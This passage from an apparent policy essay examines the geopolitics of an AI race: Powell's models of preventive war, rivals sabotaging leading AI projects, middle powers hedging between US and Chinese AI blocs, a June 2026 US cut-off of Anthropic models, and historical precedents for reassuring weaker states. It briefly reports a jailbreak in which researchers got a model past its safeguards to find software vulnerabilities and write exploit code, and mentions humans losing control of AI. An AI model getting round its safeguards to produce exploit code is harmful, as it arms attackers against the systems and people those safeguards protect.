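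Powell's own model is more general, and it treats the cost of war differently. It compares two quantities in each period. One is how much more the rising state will be able to secure by fighting next period than it can now. The other is the bargaining surplus, meaning everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. In symbols, war follows if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

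Here M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining states can secure by fighting, B is the present value of all the benefits, and δ is how much the states value the next period relative to this one. War destroys a fraction d of all later benefits, whereas the simplified example has a single cost. The declining state also makes the offers, which gives it a stronger bargaining position than the weaker state has in the example.

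In a preventive war, a declining state attacks to avoid being weaker later. In Powell's model, if the states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in its rival's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20 percent of the benefits, the rival's chance has to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no jump is large enough. Nuclear war would probably destroy more than half, so in this model it is almost never worth starting one to stop a rival from growing. But if an attack would destroy only 5 percent of the benefits and could settle the dispute, a jump of little more than five points would be enough.

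Powell also considers disputes over things that are sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives one up is weaker in the next round of bargaining and may have to give up more. James Fearon had shown that this need not lead to war if the state can make small concessions that each shift the balance only slightly. Powell shows that it can lead to war if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance abruptly, though the shift must be fairly large if war does lasting damage. Under the settlement, weaker states would also be giving up a source of power, because a state that stops training large models may lose the ability to bargain over anything else. A demand to close every large data centre at once would therefore be riskier than a demand to close them in stages.

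Better information would not necessarily prevent these wars. Powell argues that Britain fought in 1939 after it became more certain about Hitler and concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Inspectors in an AI leader's data centres might calm other governments if they found a smaller lead than expected. But if they found that the leader was a year from a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals would know they had only a year to act.

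### Would rivals sabotage or attack the leading project?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict a standoff they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that tried to dominate the others with AI would have to expect them to disable its project before it finished. Rivals could begin with spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly damage a training run. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power plants, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leader could not prevent this. They say that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground could take three to five times as long.

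Sabotage is attractive to a declining state because it would harm that state much less than war would. It might also help to keep the peace if it slowed the leader down, since it is easier to compensate the declining state for a slower shift in power. But a war in Powell's model settles the dispute for good, while sabotage of a training run may delay the leader by only a few months. The saboteur would have to attack repeatedly, and the leader's AI might be getting better at protecting the leader's networks. A rival that expected its attacks to stop working would have reason to make a large one early.

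Hendrycks and colleagues support their prediction with Cold War examples. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so the examples are better evidence that governments consider preventive attacks than that they carry them out. Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment, is a better precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons.

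Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions behind the case for an American race. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want to survive. If so, China has as much reason to stop an American project as the United States has to start one. They allow exceptions for a rival that does not understand what is at stake, does not know about the project, or expects to win the race itself. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that neither raced and races only if it expects the other to.

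The last exception disappears as the lead grows. While China thinks it can catch up, it has reason to put its money into its own models, but if it falls clearly behind, it has to choose between accepting the American lead and trying to stop it. Katzke and Futerman assume the decisive advantage without trying to show that it is possible, so their argument is conditional. They also leave little room for a settlement, though a rival that believed the leader's promises might let the project go ahead even if it was sure it would succeed.

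Even those promises might not be enough. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in an AI race: a rival may win, the race may set off a war, or humans may lose control of the resulting AI. The third danger gives other governments a reason to interfere whatever the leader's intentions. Japan might be sure that the United States would never harm it and still want to stop an American project that it thought nobody could control.

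Rendall and colleagues are less certain about the danger of war than Hendrycks and his co-authors. States have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But superintelligence is still only theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks also might not stop a rival's project. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to keep a nuclear-armed rival from an apparently harmless activity, and they cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on preventive attack. They add that governments might risk war anyway, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories.

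Nuclear weapons reduce the danger in two ways. The leader can threaten to retaliate if anyone bombs its data centres, and a weaker nuclear state has less reason to attack if its own arsenal will still work after the leader has pulled ahead. Fearon thinks it will, because the weaker side has so many countermeasures. In the simplified example, an arsenal that secured more than 11 percent of the later benefits would keep the peace without any promise from the leader. An arsenal should secure far more than that if the dispute is about survival, but it would secure much less in a dispute about who controls the world's software. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

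A large attack on the leader therefore seems unlikely while both sides trust their nuclear deterrents, but spying and limited sabotage seem much more plausible. Few states could do even these. China and Russia could probably do serious damage to an American project, but most of the countries a leader would offer a settlement to could not.

### Outgrowing the others without force

A leader might not need to threaten anyone. If chips can do the work of skilled workers, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, the leader could spend its profits on more chips and pull further ahead each year.

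A persistent difference in growth rates adds up quickly. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of world output and grows by 20 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 percent. The leader would have half of world output after a little more than seven years and 90 percent after about 22. By then the other countries would be nearly twice as rich as when they started, and the leader would have taken nothing from them.

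Growth of 20 percent a year may never happen. Rendall and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also note sceptics' reply that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production. Factories, power stations and mines take time to build even when the design work is free. A smaller difference in growth would have the same effect over a longer period.

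Alliance theory offers little guidance here, because it deals mainly with the fear of attack. In Walt's theory, states judge threats by armies and intentions, and the great powers that Levy and Thompson studied tolerated sea powers that grew rich through trade. Fiammenghi says that a state should provoke balancing whether it gains capabilities abroad or through production at home, but he takes his threshold for balancing from the history of European land powers, whose neighbours had reason to fear their armies. Powell lists different rates of economic growth among the causes of shifts in power, but in his model the two states divide the same amount in every period. The model therefore leaves out the case in which the weaker state gets richer every year while its share of the total shrinks.

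In that case, a government that wants to resist would find it difficult. No army crosses a border, and power may never shift fast enough in a single year to justify a war. A country that stops buying the leader's models makes itself poorer, and it hardly slows the leader unless many other customers stop too. An alliance against the leader would have to persuade its members to give up growth now to avoid a dependence that might hurt them in twenty years.

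Wealth can still become military power later. Powell describes a separate route to war in which a state attacks because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A country that the leader was outgrowing would face an extreme form of this problem, because it would have to spend a larger share of its income on defence every year just to keep up. By the time the cost became unbearable, it might be too weak to attack. To resist at all, it would have to start while the lead still looked like ordinary commercial success, when voters would find it hardest to see why they should pay for it.

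## Can weaker states hedge, and for how long?

A government unwilling to bear the burden of resisting so early may be just as reluctant to sign the leader's settlement. It can put off the choice by hedging between the two great powers.

### What counts as hedging

The idea of hedging comes mostly from research on Southeast Asia, where governments wanted to trade with a rising China without ending up under its control. Evelyn Goh's *Meeting the China Challenge* (2005) described hedging as what states do when they cannot decide on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality. They take a middle position to avoid choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other. Southeast Asian governments drew China into regional trade and diplomacy while encouraging the United States to stay militarily involved.

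In *The Essence of Hedging* (2008), a study of Malaysia and Singapore, Kuik Cheng-Chwee stressed that hedgers deliberately pursue policies that counteract each other. Trade and a degree of deference bring benefits if the rising power turns out to be friendly, while stronger armed forces and defence ties with another power limit the damage if it does not. A Malaysian government could do something similar with AI by renting American models for its ministries, buying cheaper Chinese systems for its schools, and training engineers who could keep basic services running without either. This would cost more than relying on one supplier, but the government would lose less if a supplier cut it off.

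Darren Lim and Zack Cooper argued in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015) that the word "hedging" was being used too broadly. Nearly every country in Asia traded with China, including some whose security policy was firmly tied to the United States, and this trade did little harm to their relations with Washington. Lim and Cooper therefore reserved the term for security policy. By their definition, a state hedges when it leaves the great powers unsure how far it shares their security interests, and so gives up some of the protection that a clear alignment would bring.

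Much of what writers on AI call hedging would fail this test. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, lists hedging as one of four approaches and uses the term for drawing on AI capabilities from different countries. A bank that runs one American and one Chinese model does that too, and neither government need care. But commerce is harder to separate from security in AI than in most trade, because a model that drafts a ministry's letters may also find vulnerabilities in a neighbour's networks. A leader can also treat a purchase as a test of loyalty. The useful part of Lim and Cooper's objection is the question of what a state risks by dealing with both sides.

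Weaker states can hedge only if there are at least two powers worth courting, neither can demand exclusivity, and it is uncertain which will prevail. A state with only one possible supplier cannot hedge, and a state that knows which power will win has little reason to maintain good relations with the loser.

### Two blocs and a country in both

The United States and China are both worth courting in AI, and no third country comes close. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, the two released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, against 13 from everyone else. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. For most purposes a government can live with a model that is seven months behind, so China would remain a real alternative unless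 the lag grew to several years.

Each of the two powers now has its own bloc. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* counts 24 signatories of its declaration in the summer of 2026, including the United States, with Taiwan as a "participating non-signatory". The declaration does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would, which makes it easy to join but leaves a member with no obvious legal remedy if Washington excludes it.

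China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) lists Brazil among the founders. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement. The organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. China says the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and building capacity in the Global South, so most of the benefits to members have been promised but not yet delivered.

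Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to enter Pax Silica and three weeks later to Shanghai to sign the Chinese agreement. Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a deal the Kazakh government signed for investment of up to $10 billion, involving the American chip company Nvidia, to build a "data center valley". Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials. Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity, which both powers want. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, said that her country did not want a "binary choice" but was in a "very precarious spot".

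The American position on exclusivity has hardened. IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* quotes the State Department at the launch calling Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others". By October 2026, Fortune reports, the department was saying that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advanced a competing vision. Kazakhstan's membership of the Chinese organisation could now harm its relations with Washington, so Kazakhstan is closer to hedging in Lim and Cooper's strict sense than it was when Madiyev signed.

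Much depends on how Washington interprets "substantively". It could decide that attending meetings in Shanghai is harmless but that adopting Chinese technical standards is not. The vagueness lets Kazakhstan stay in both blocs for now, but also lets Washington choose when to object. A government in that position would probably avoid anything in the Chinese organisation that looked important, and so gain little from membership.

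On 15 November ten Pax Silica participants signed a further declaration in San Francisco: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) commits them to set up working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. It also reaffirms the importance of cooperating on enforcement to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". A signatory that took this seriously would find it awkward to let a Chinese company run its data centres. Segal had described India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as seeking to depend less on both Washington and Beijing, but several of them have now formally moved closer to Washington. Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did more than half of the countries on the earlier list, so its absence does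 not show that Washington has punished it.

Other governments hedge without joining both groups. Indonesia belongs to the Chinese organisation and has not signed the Pax Silica declaration, but according to Mondaq it appears to have separate arrangements with American entities. These arrangements attract less attention than membership, and Washington would have to object to them one at a time.

China has been more tolerant of countries that work with both sides. It advertises its organisation as open and inclusive, and its embassy in Washington said that AI "should not be owned by major countries". In the Fortune report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes this to Beijing's need to win over third countries to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has a network of allies. If Chan is right, China might become less tolerant once it was well ahead in AI. It could then set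 exclusive terms of its own, and the United States might try to win over Kazakhstan.

Rivalry could also make both powers less willing to share AI with other states. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a government which expects advanced AI to give a decisive military advantage will guard its best systems from third parties, because anything it shares might reach its opponent. A country with friends on both sides would then look like a likely source of leaks. Kazakhstan could lose access to American models because of its ties with Beijing, even if it had never acted against American interests.

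Analysts disagree about how long it will stay uncertain which side will prevail. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting …* calls it "genuinely unclear" which country will develop superintelligence first, or which would win the industrial expansion that might follow. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that the uncertainty will not last once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, because the leader's advantage can then only grow. Theft of the leader's work, or shortages of chips or power, could still prolong the uncertainty.

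While it is unclear who will win, weaker states have something to bargain with, because a leader that fears losing needs their help. Forethought recommends that Britain, Japan and similar countries use this leverage to secure continued access to frontier AI in return for supporting the United States. This is closer to bandwagoning for profit than to hedging, and a country that followed the advice would suffer badly if China won. But if a country hedged until the result was clear, the winner might no longer need anything from it.

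### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026 Washington showed other governments how quickly access to AI models can end. Anthropic had first shared its Mythos model in April with a limited group of companies and institutions, because the model was unusually good at finding software weaknesses. It then announced plans to extend access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. On 9 June it released two new models built on the same underlying system. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale.

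The order came three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive covering "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". It applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as to customers abroad. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

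The government was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models and reported that they could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but nothing in either side's account suggests that Washington was trying to extract a concession from its allies. The allies lost access because of a domestic safety dispute they had no part in.

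European officials objected politely, because their governments wanted to regain access and had little leverage. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode another illustration of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. According to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026), the digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, and remained a reliable partner.

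Washington relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after the administration asked it to. The department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners with the government.

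The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised American agencies early access to important new models, quick warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for their research. These promises gave Washington more influence over future releases, but they gave a ministry in Paris or Tokyo no new right to keep using a model it had paid for.

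The interruption probably did little lasting damage, because it lasted less than three weeks and customers could use older Anthropic models in the meantime. It matters more because it suggests that being a close ally of Washington does not guarantee access. The order covered British and Chinese officials equally, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A state that had relied entirely on Washington was no better placed that evening than one that had hedged.

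A future order might also do less harm to the United States. In June, American customers lost the models too, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider controls to establish their users' nationality. Once AI companies can do that reliably, Washington will be able to cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, and it will face less pressure at home to restore access.

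### What a state could fall back on

The European researchers quoted by The Decoder agreed that the cut-off was a wake-up call but drew opposite conclusions. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable and should secure access through contracts and credible trade threats. They disagree partly about what a fallback is for. A fallback model can keep a tax office running without being near the frontier, but it may have to be close to the frontier to protect that office from hackers using the best systems in the world.

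Domestic data centres are the most visible fallback, but on their own they provide the least independence. The June order applied to people according to their nationality, wherever they were, so a French ministry using Fable 5 from a server near Paris would have lost it at the same moment as everyone else. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, points out that states building their own military AI still need foreign chips, models and cloud services. Data centres are also vulnerable to attack. During the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A state needs computing power at home, because no other fallback would work in a crisis without it, but it also needs a model that nobody abroad can switch off.

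A weaker state could train its own AI model, but only a few countries could do this to a high standard. The best European example, the French company Mistral, is not encouraging. In a statement reported by The Decoder, Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years. He added that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity, and that German power generation had dropped back to its 1985 level. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thought Europe would need several developers of its own rather than one.

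Almost no weaker state could afford to catch up with the frontier alone. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* reports an estimate by Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, that catching up would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. This is why most such proposals involve countries acting together. A national model well behind the frontier would cost far less and might be worth having for government records, local languages and public services, where reliability matters more than advanced capability, but it would not give the state much bargaining power.

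Open-weight models are the most practical fallback for most states. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough chips can run a copy. Neither the developer nor its government can withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded. Kenya could not train a good large model today, but it could store several and keep a small data centre to run them.

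How good this fallback is depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months on its index of general capabilities, counting American as well as Chinese open models. The estimate is a year old and predates Mythos, so the lag may have changed. An average across many benchmarks can also hide a larger gap in a field such as hacking. In Anthropic's tests after the June order, Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities that had alarmed Washington. But Anthropic maintained that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting such flaws.

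A lag measured in months also matters more when progress is fast. Suppose the length of the jobs the best models can finish doubles every D months, and open models trail by L months. An open model can then finish jobs 2^(−L/D) times as long as the best model can. With a lag of six months and a doubling time of six months, it can finish jobs half as long. If the doubling time falls to two months and the lag stays at six, it can finish jobs only an eighth as long, which makes it a much poorer substitute for the best model.

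The supply of open models could also end. Hein warned that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep publishing their weights. A Chinese company might stop because it wanted to charge for its best work, or because Beijing had decided that the work was too valuable to give away. States that had built their systems on its models could keep using the old ones, but they would fall further behind every month. A country that relies on Chinese open models because it fears an American cut-off therefore shifts part of its dependence to Beijing. That dependence is milder, because Beijing cannot take back models that have already been released.

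Open models can improve a state's terms even if it never switches to them. *Digital swing states*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times, suggests that middle powers build a credible threat to move to open-weight models if Washington restricts access or chip exports. The threat works only if the officials making it could carry it out. A health service would have a believable alternative if it had tested its software on an open model and found that it ran acceptably, but not if it had used only American systems for ten years, however good the open models had become.

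### How long hedging can last

The Carnegie Endowment published four scenarios in October 2026 that help show when these alternatives would be enough. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) build them from two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", their term for how far the best systems are ahead of open-source models and other inexpensive substitutes. Each variable can be high or low, which gives "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". They note that the variables are not fully independent and that the world may move from one scenario to another.

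In Chokepoint World, AI progresses quickly and the gap between the United States and China is large. More computing power dramatically improves models, and the United States keeps its lead in chips partly by enforcing its export controls. American laboratories also learn to prevent distillation, which is training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, so China loses a cheap way of catching up. As models' military and hacking abilities grow well beyond those of Mythos, security agencies push to limit their distribution. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see the beginnings of such limits in the June restrictions.

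Hedging would fail in that world because China would no longer be an adequate second supplier, Washington would be able to demand exclusivity and have reason to, and there would be little doubt about who was winning. States could still run open models, but these would be poor substitutes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise some middle powers to look instead for a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. This scenario assumes an American lead. If China led, the same reasoning would apply to access to Chinese models, but a position in the American supply chain would be much less useful.

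If progress is slow and the gap is large, the best models would still be scarce and the leader could ration them, but other governments would have longer to respond. A country could sign up for American access while it built data centres and trained staff, and the capability it was aiming for could still be within reach after several years of work. This hedge would be good enough for ordinary public services but weakest in cyber defence, where second-best models may lose to the best ones.

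If AI progress were fast but the gap between the leader and its followers were small, weaker states could hedge against a cut-off fairly easily, because good alternatives would appear soon after each frontier model. Adopting them in time would be harder. A government that took three years to approve new software would always be using outdated systems, whether they were American or Chinese. Hostile states and criminals would also get the cheap models, so a secure supply of AI would not make the country safe.

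Hedging works best when progress is slow and the gap is small. A state could then buy from whichever side offered better terms, keep an open model in reserve, and lose little if either supplier stopped selling to it. Kazakhstan's policy makes good sense under these conditions, as long as Washington does not enforce its rule on trusted partners. If it did, Kazakhstan might lose investment and chips but would still have access to capable AI.

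The conditions of late 2026 do not fit any single scenario well. The last averages for open and Chinese models suggested a modest gap, but the June order showed that the United States would restrict models before the gap became large. Hedging therefore still seems possible for most countries, though they cannot tell for how long. A country can lose access in an evening, but it needs years to build power stations or train engineers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that leverage at a chokepoint would be valuable in almost every future, and they note that Taiwan owes its position to semiconductor investments it began in the early 1980s. A state that waited until the leader was obvious would have to start similar work when the leader had the least reason to wait for it to catch up.

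## How have leading powers reassured weaker states before?

A weaker state that can no longer hedge has to decide whether to believe the leader's promises. Governments have faced this decision before, mostly after great wars, when the winner was suddenly much stronger than everyone else. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, an offer that closely resembles an AI settlement.

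### Why a strong state might limit itself

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) describes three things a state can do with the windfall of power it gains by winning a major war. It can dominate the other states, using its strength to win one dispute after another, it can abandon them and withdraw, or it can try to turn its advantage into a lasting order. To build that order, it has to persuade the others that it will neither exploit nor desert them.

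A leader that wants such an order has to practise strategic restraint, which means limiting its own use of power so that others accept the order. It joins institutions whose rules also apply to it. Weaker states commit to the same rules while they are too weak to demand better ones. The leader gives up some of what it could take today in return for an order that should still favour it after its strength has faded.

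Weaker states risk less by joining because the rules, in Ikenberry's phrase, "limit the returns to power", so a state that loses a dispute does not lose everything. An opposition party can accept losing an election if the winner cannot abolish the next one. Similarly, a small country has less to fear from a large neighbour that must take a trade dispute to a tribunal, where the neighbour's size helps it much less than in a private negotiation.

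Institutions reassure weaker states only if they are hard to leave. Ikenberry thinks they become harder to leave with age, because governments build their routines and plans around them. He also expects a larger lead to make the bargain easier, since a stronger leader can give up more and weaker states are more afraid of having no agreement. If he is right, a very large lead in AI would not by itself prevent a settlement.

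### 1815, 1919 and 1945

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was in the strongest position, and the great powers discussed a general guarantee of one another's security. Ikenberry argues that the proposal failed because most of the governments could not make binding commitments. Russian foreign policy, for example, depended on the rather eccentric views of Tsar Alexander I, and other governments could not be sure that he would keep them.

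In 1919 most of the Western powers were democracies, and Woodrow Wilson proposed far more ambitious institutions. European governments feared both that the United States would dominate them and that it would leave, so they wanted commitments that would restrain it and keep it involved. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach, and blames its failure on Wilson's stubbornness, poor American diplomacy and quarrels among the allies. The Senate refused to ratify the peace treaty, and the United States never joined the League of Nations.

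The United States had a much larger lead in 1945 than it had in 1919, or than Britain had in 1815. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. It tried to commit other countries while leaving itself as free as possible, but it accepted some limits. Ikenberry admits that the Soviet threat also held these countries together, which makes it hard to judge what the institutions achieved while that threat lasted. He therefore relies heavily on the institutions having outlasted the Cold War.

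Regime type matters in his comparison because foreigners can see how a democracy makes its decisions and can try to influence them. A Japanese diplomat in Washington can read what Congress is debating, talk to its members and hire lobbyists. A democratic government also usually needs many people's agreement to change course, whereas Alexander could do so alone. By this reasoning, a Chinese AI leader would find it harder than an American one to make its commitments believable. Beijing could reply that its government does not change every four years, but other countries would have little way of knowing whether it was about to change its mind.

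The three cases are few and differ in several ways at once. The 1945 order had the most powerful leader, mostly democratic members and, soon afterwards, a common enemy, so any of these could explain its success. The failure of 1919 also complicates the argument about democracy, because a democratic legislature blocked the commitment. *Pushing Restraint*, a review of the book in The National Interest, adds that the book's cases examine priorities rather than how peace was made. A leader's priorities are weaker evidence of restraint than a case in which a rule stopped the leader from doing something it wanted to do.

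### Authority as a bargain

David Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) describes a similar exchange, but Lake thinks it gives the leader authority over the others. The leader provides order, for example by protecting a country and keeping its trade routes open. In return, the weaker government accepts the leader's right to command it on certain matters. It might let the leader decide whom it may ally with but keep control of its own taxes and courts. Lake thinks a leader must show restraint to keep this authority, because weaker states will withdraw their consent if they expect the leader to abuse them.

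David Lake measured American authority over a country partly by the number of American troops there and by how far the country depended on American trade. Countries under more American authority tended to spend less on their own defence, trade more openly and join American-led wars more often. This suggests that they got something valuable in return. It does not show that they consented freely, since American troops may be in a country because its government wanted them or because it could not make them leave. Countries that spend less on defence also find it harder to withdraw their consent later.

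Lake's bargain protects the weaker state only if the leader needs its cooperation. If Japan stopped recognising American authority, the United States could lose its bases there, which would be a serious setback. An AI leader that wanted nothing from Kenya would lose very little if Kenya were no longer willing to obey it.

### Can institutions hold a state that is strong enough to leave?

Schweller made a more basic objection to Ikenberry in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), arguing that institutions do not restrain a state strong enough to leave them. A leader may follow the rules for decades because they suit it, and other governments cannot tell this apart from real restraint until the rules become inconvenient. A larger lead makes the problem worse, because the leader has less to fear from leaving. Ikenberry expects a larger lead to make the bargain easier, so the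 two disagree most about very large leads, which is the case that matters for AI.

American conduct in 2025 and 2026 supports Schweller on the main point. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. A year later he ordered it to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them United Nations bodies. In April 2025 he announced tariffs on almost every trading partner, including allies, that exceeded the limits the United States had accepted at the World Trade Organization. The affected governments could complain there, but its appeal body had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. In January 2026 he threatened several European allies with further tariffs to press Denmark to sell Greenland, then dropped the threat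 within days.

Cheating was clearly possible among the industrial democracies, although Ikenberry had written that their relations were so deep that it either could not happen or would not really matter. Whether it will matter is less certain, since the other members may keep most of these institutions going and the United States may one day return, as it did to the Paris agreement in 2021.

American law restrained the president more than international rules did. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them, though the administration quickly imposed new ones under a different law. Since December 2023 a president has also been barred by statute from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. This fits Ikenberry's view that democracies can bind themselves, but it suggests that they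 do so through their own courts and legislatures. A weaker state would therefore be safer with a promise that Congress had written into law than with membership of an organisation that a president can leave by signing a memorandum.

The institutions at least slowed the departures. Leaving the World Health Organization took the United States a year, because Congress had accepted a year's notice as a condition of joining in 1948. Congress had also promised that the country would pay what it owed before leaving, but the United States left without doing so. A year's notice is still worth having, since the foreign customers who lost Anthropic's models in June 2026 got none.

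### How an Athenian alliance became an empire

The Delian League began in 478 BC, after the Greeks had driven back a Persian invasion. Cities around the Aegean asked Athens to lead them against Persia because they disliked the Spartan commander. Each member supplied warships or money and had a vote in a council on the island of Delos, which also held the treasury.

According to the historian Thucydides, most members preferred to pay because their citizens did not want to serve far from home. Athens spent the money on its own fleet and grew stronger each year, while the members became less able to fight. A city that wanted to leave had no navy and little experience of war. Naxos tried to leave around 470 BC, and Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thasos rebelled in 465 after a dispute over a mine and some trading posts. It held out into a third year, then had to pull down its walls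 and surrender its ships. The treasury moved to Athens around 454, and when war with Sparta broke out in 431, only Chios and the cities of Lesbos still had their own fleets.

Athens' allies had votes in the Delian League, but the votes did not help them. In Thucydides' history, envoys from Mytilene, a city on Lesbos that rebelled in 428 BC, say that there were too many voters for the allies to unite against Athens. They add that Athens had left Mytilene independent partly to make the alliance look voluntary. Thucydides composed the speeches himself, so we cannot be sure that the envoys made these points, but they fit the events he describes.

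A state that stopped training its own AI models in return for access to the leader's would make the same choice as the Delian League cities that paid Athens instead of sending ships. It would save money at first, and its loss of independence would matter only when it wanted to disagree with the leader. The League also shows that a leader's democracy alone is a poor assurance for weaker states. Athens was the most powerful democracy in Greece and debated its policy in public, but its allies had no vote in its assembly. After Mytilene surrendered, the assembly voted to kill all the men of the city, then changed its mind the next day.

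Athens lost its empire when Sparta defeated it in 404 BC. In 377 it invited cities into a new alliance and had its promises carved in stone. It would install no garrisons or governors, collect no tribute and let no Athenian own land in allied territory, and the allies would have their own council. Many cities joined. The promises addressed specific complaints about its old league, and they were easier to believe because Athens was no longer strong enough to rule the Aegean. But Athens was soon collecting money from the allies under another name, and several of the larger members broke away in the 350s.

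### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021) explains that the plan would have spread these plants across several countries, so no country would have been left with all of them if the scheme collapsed. This was a clever assurance because each state could rely on the plants on its own territory and needed to trust the others less.

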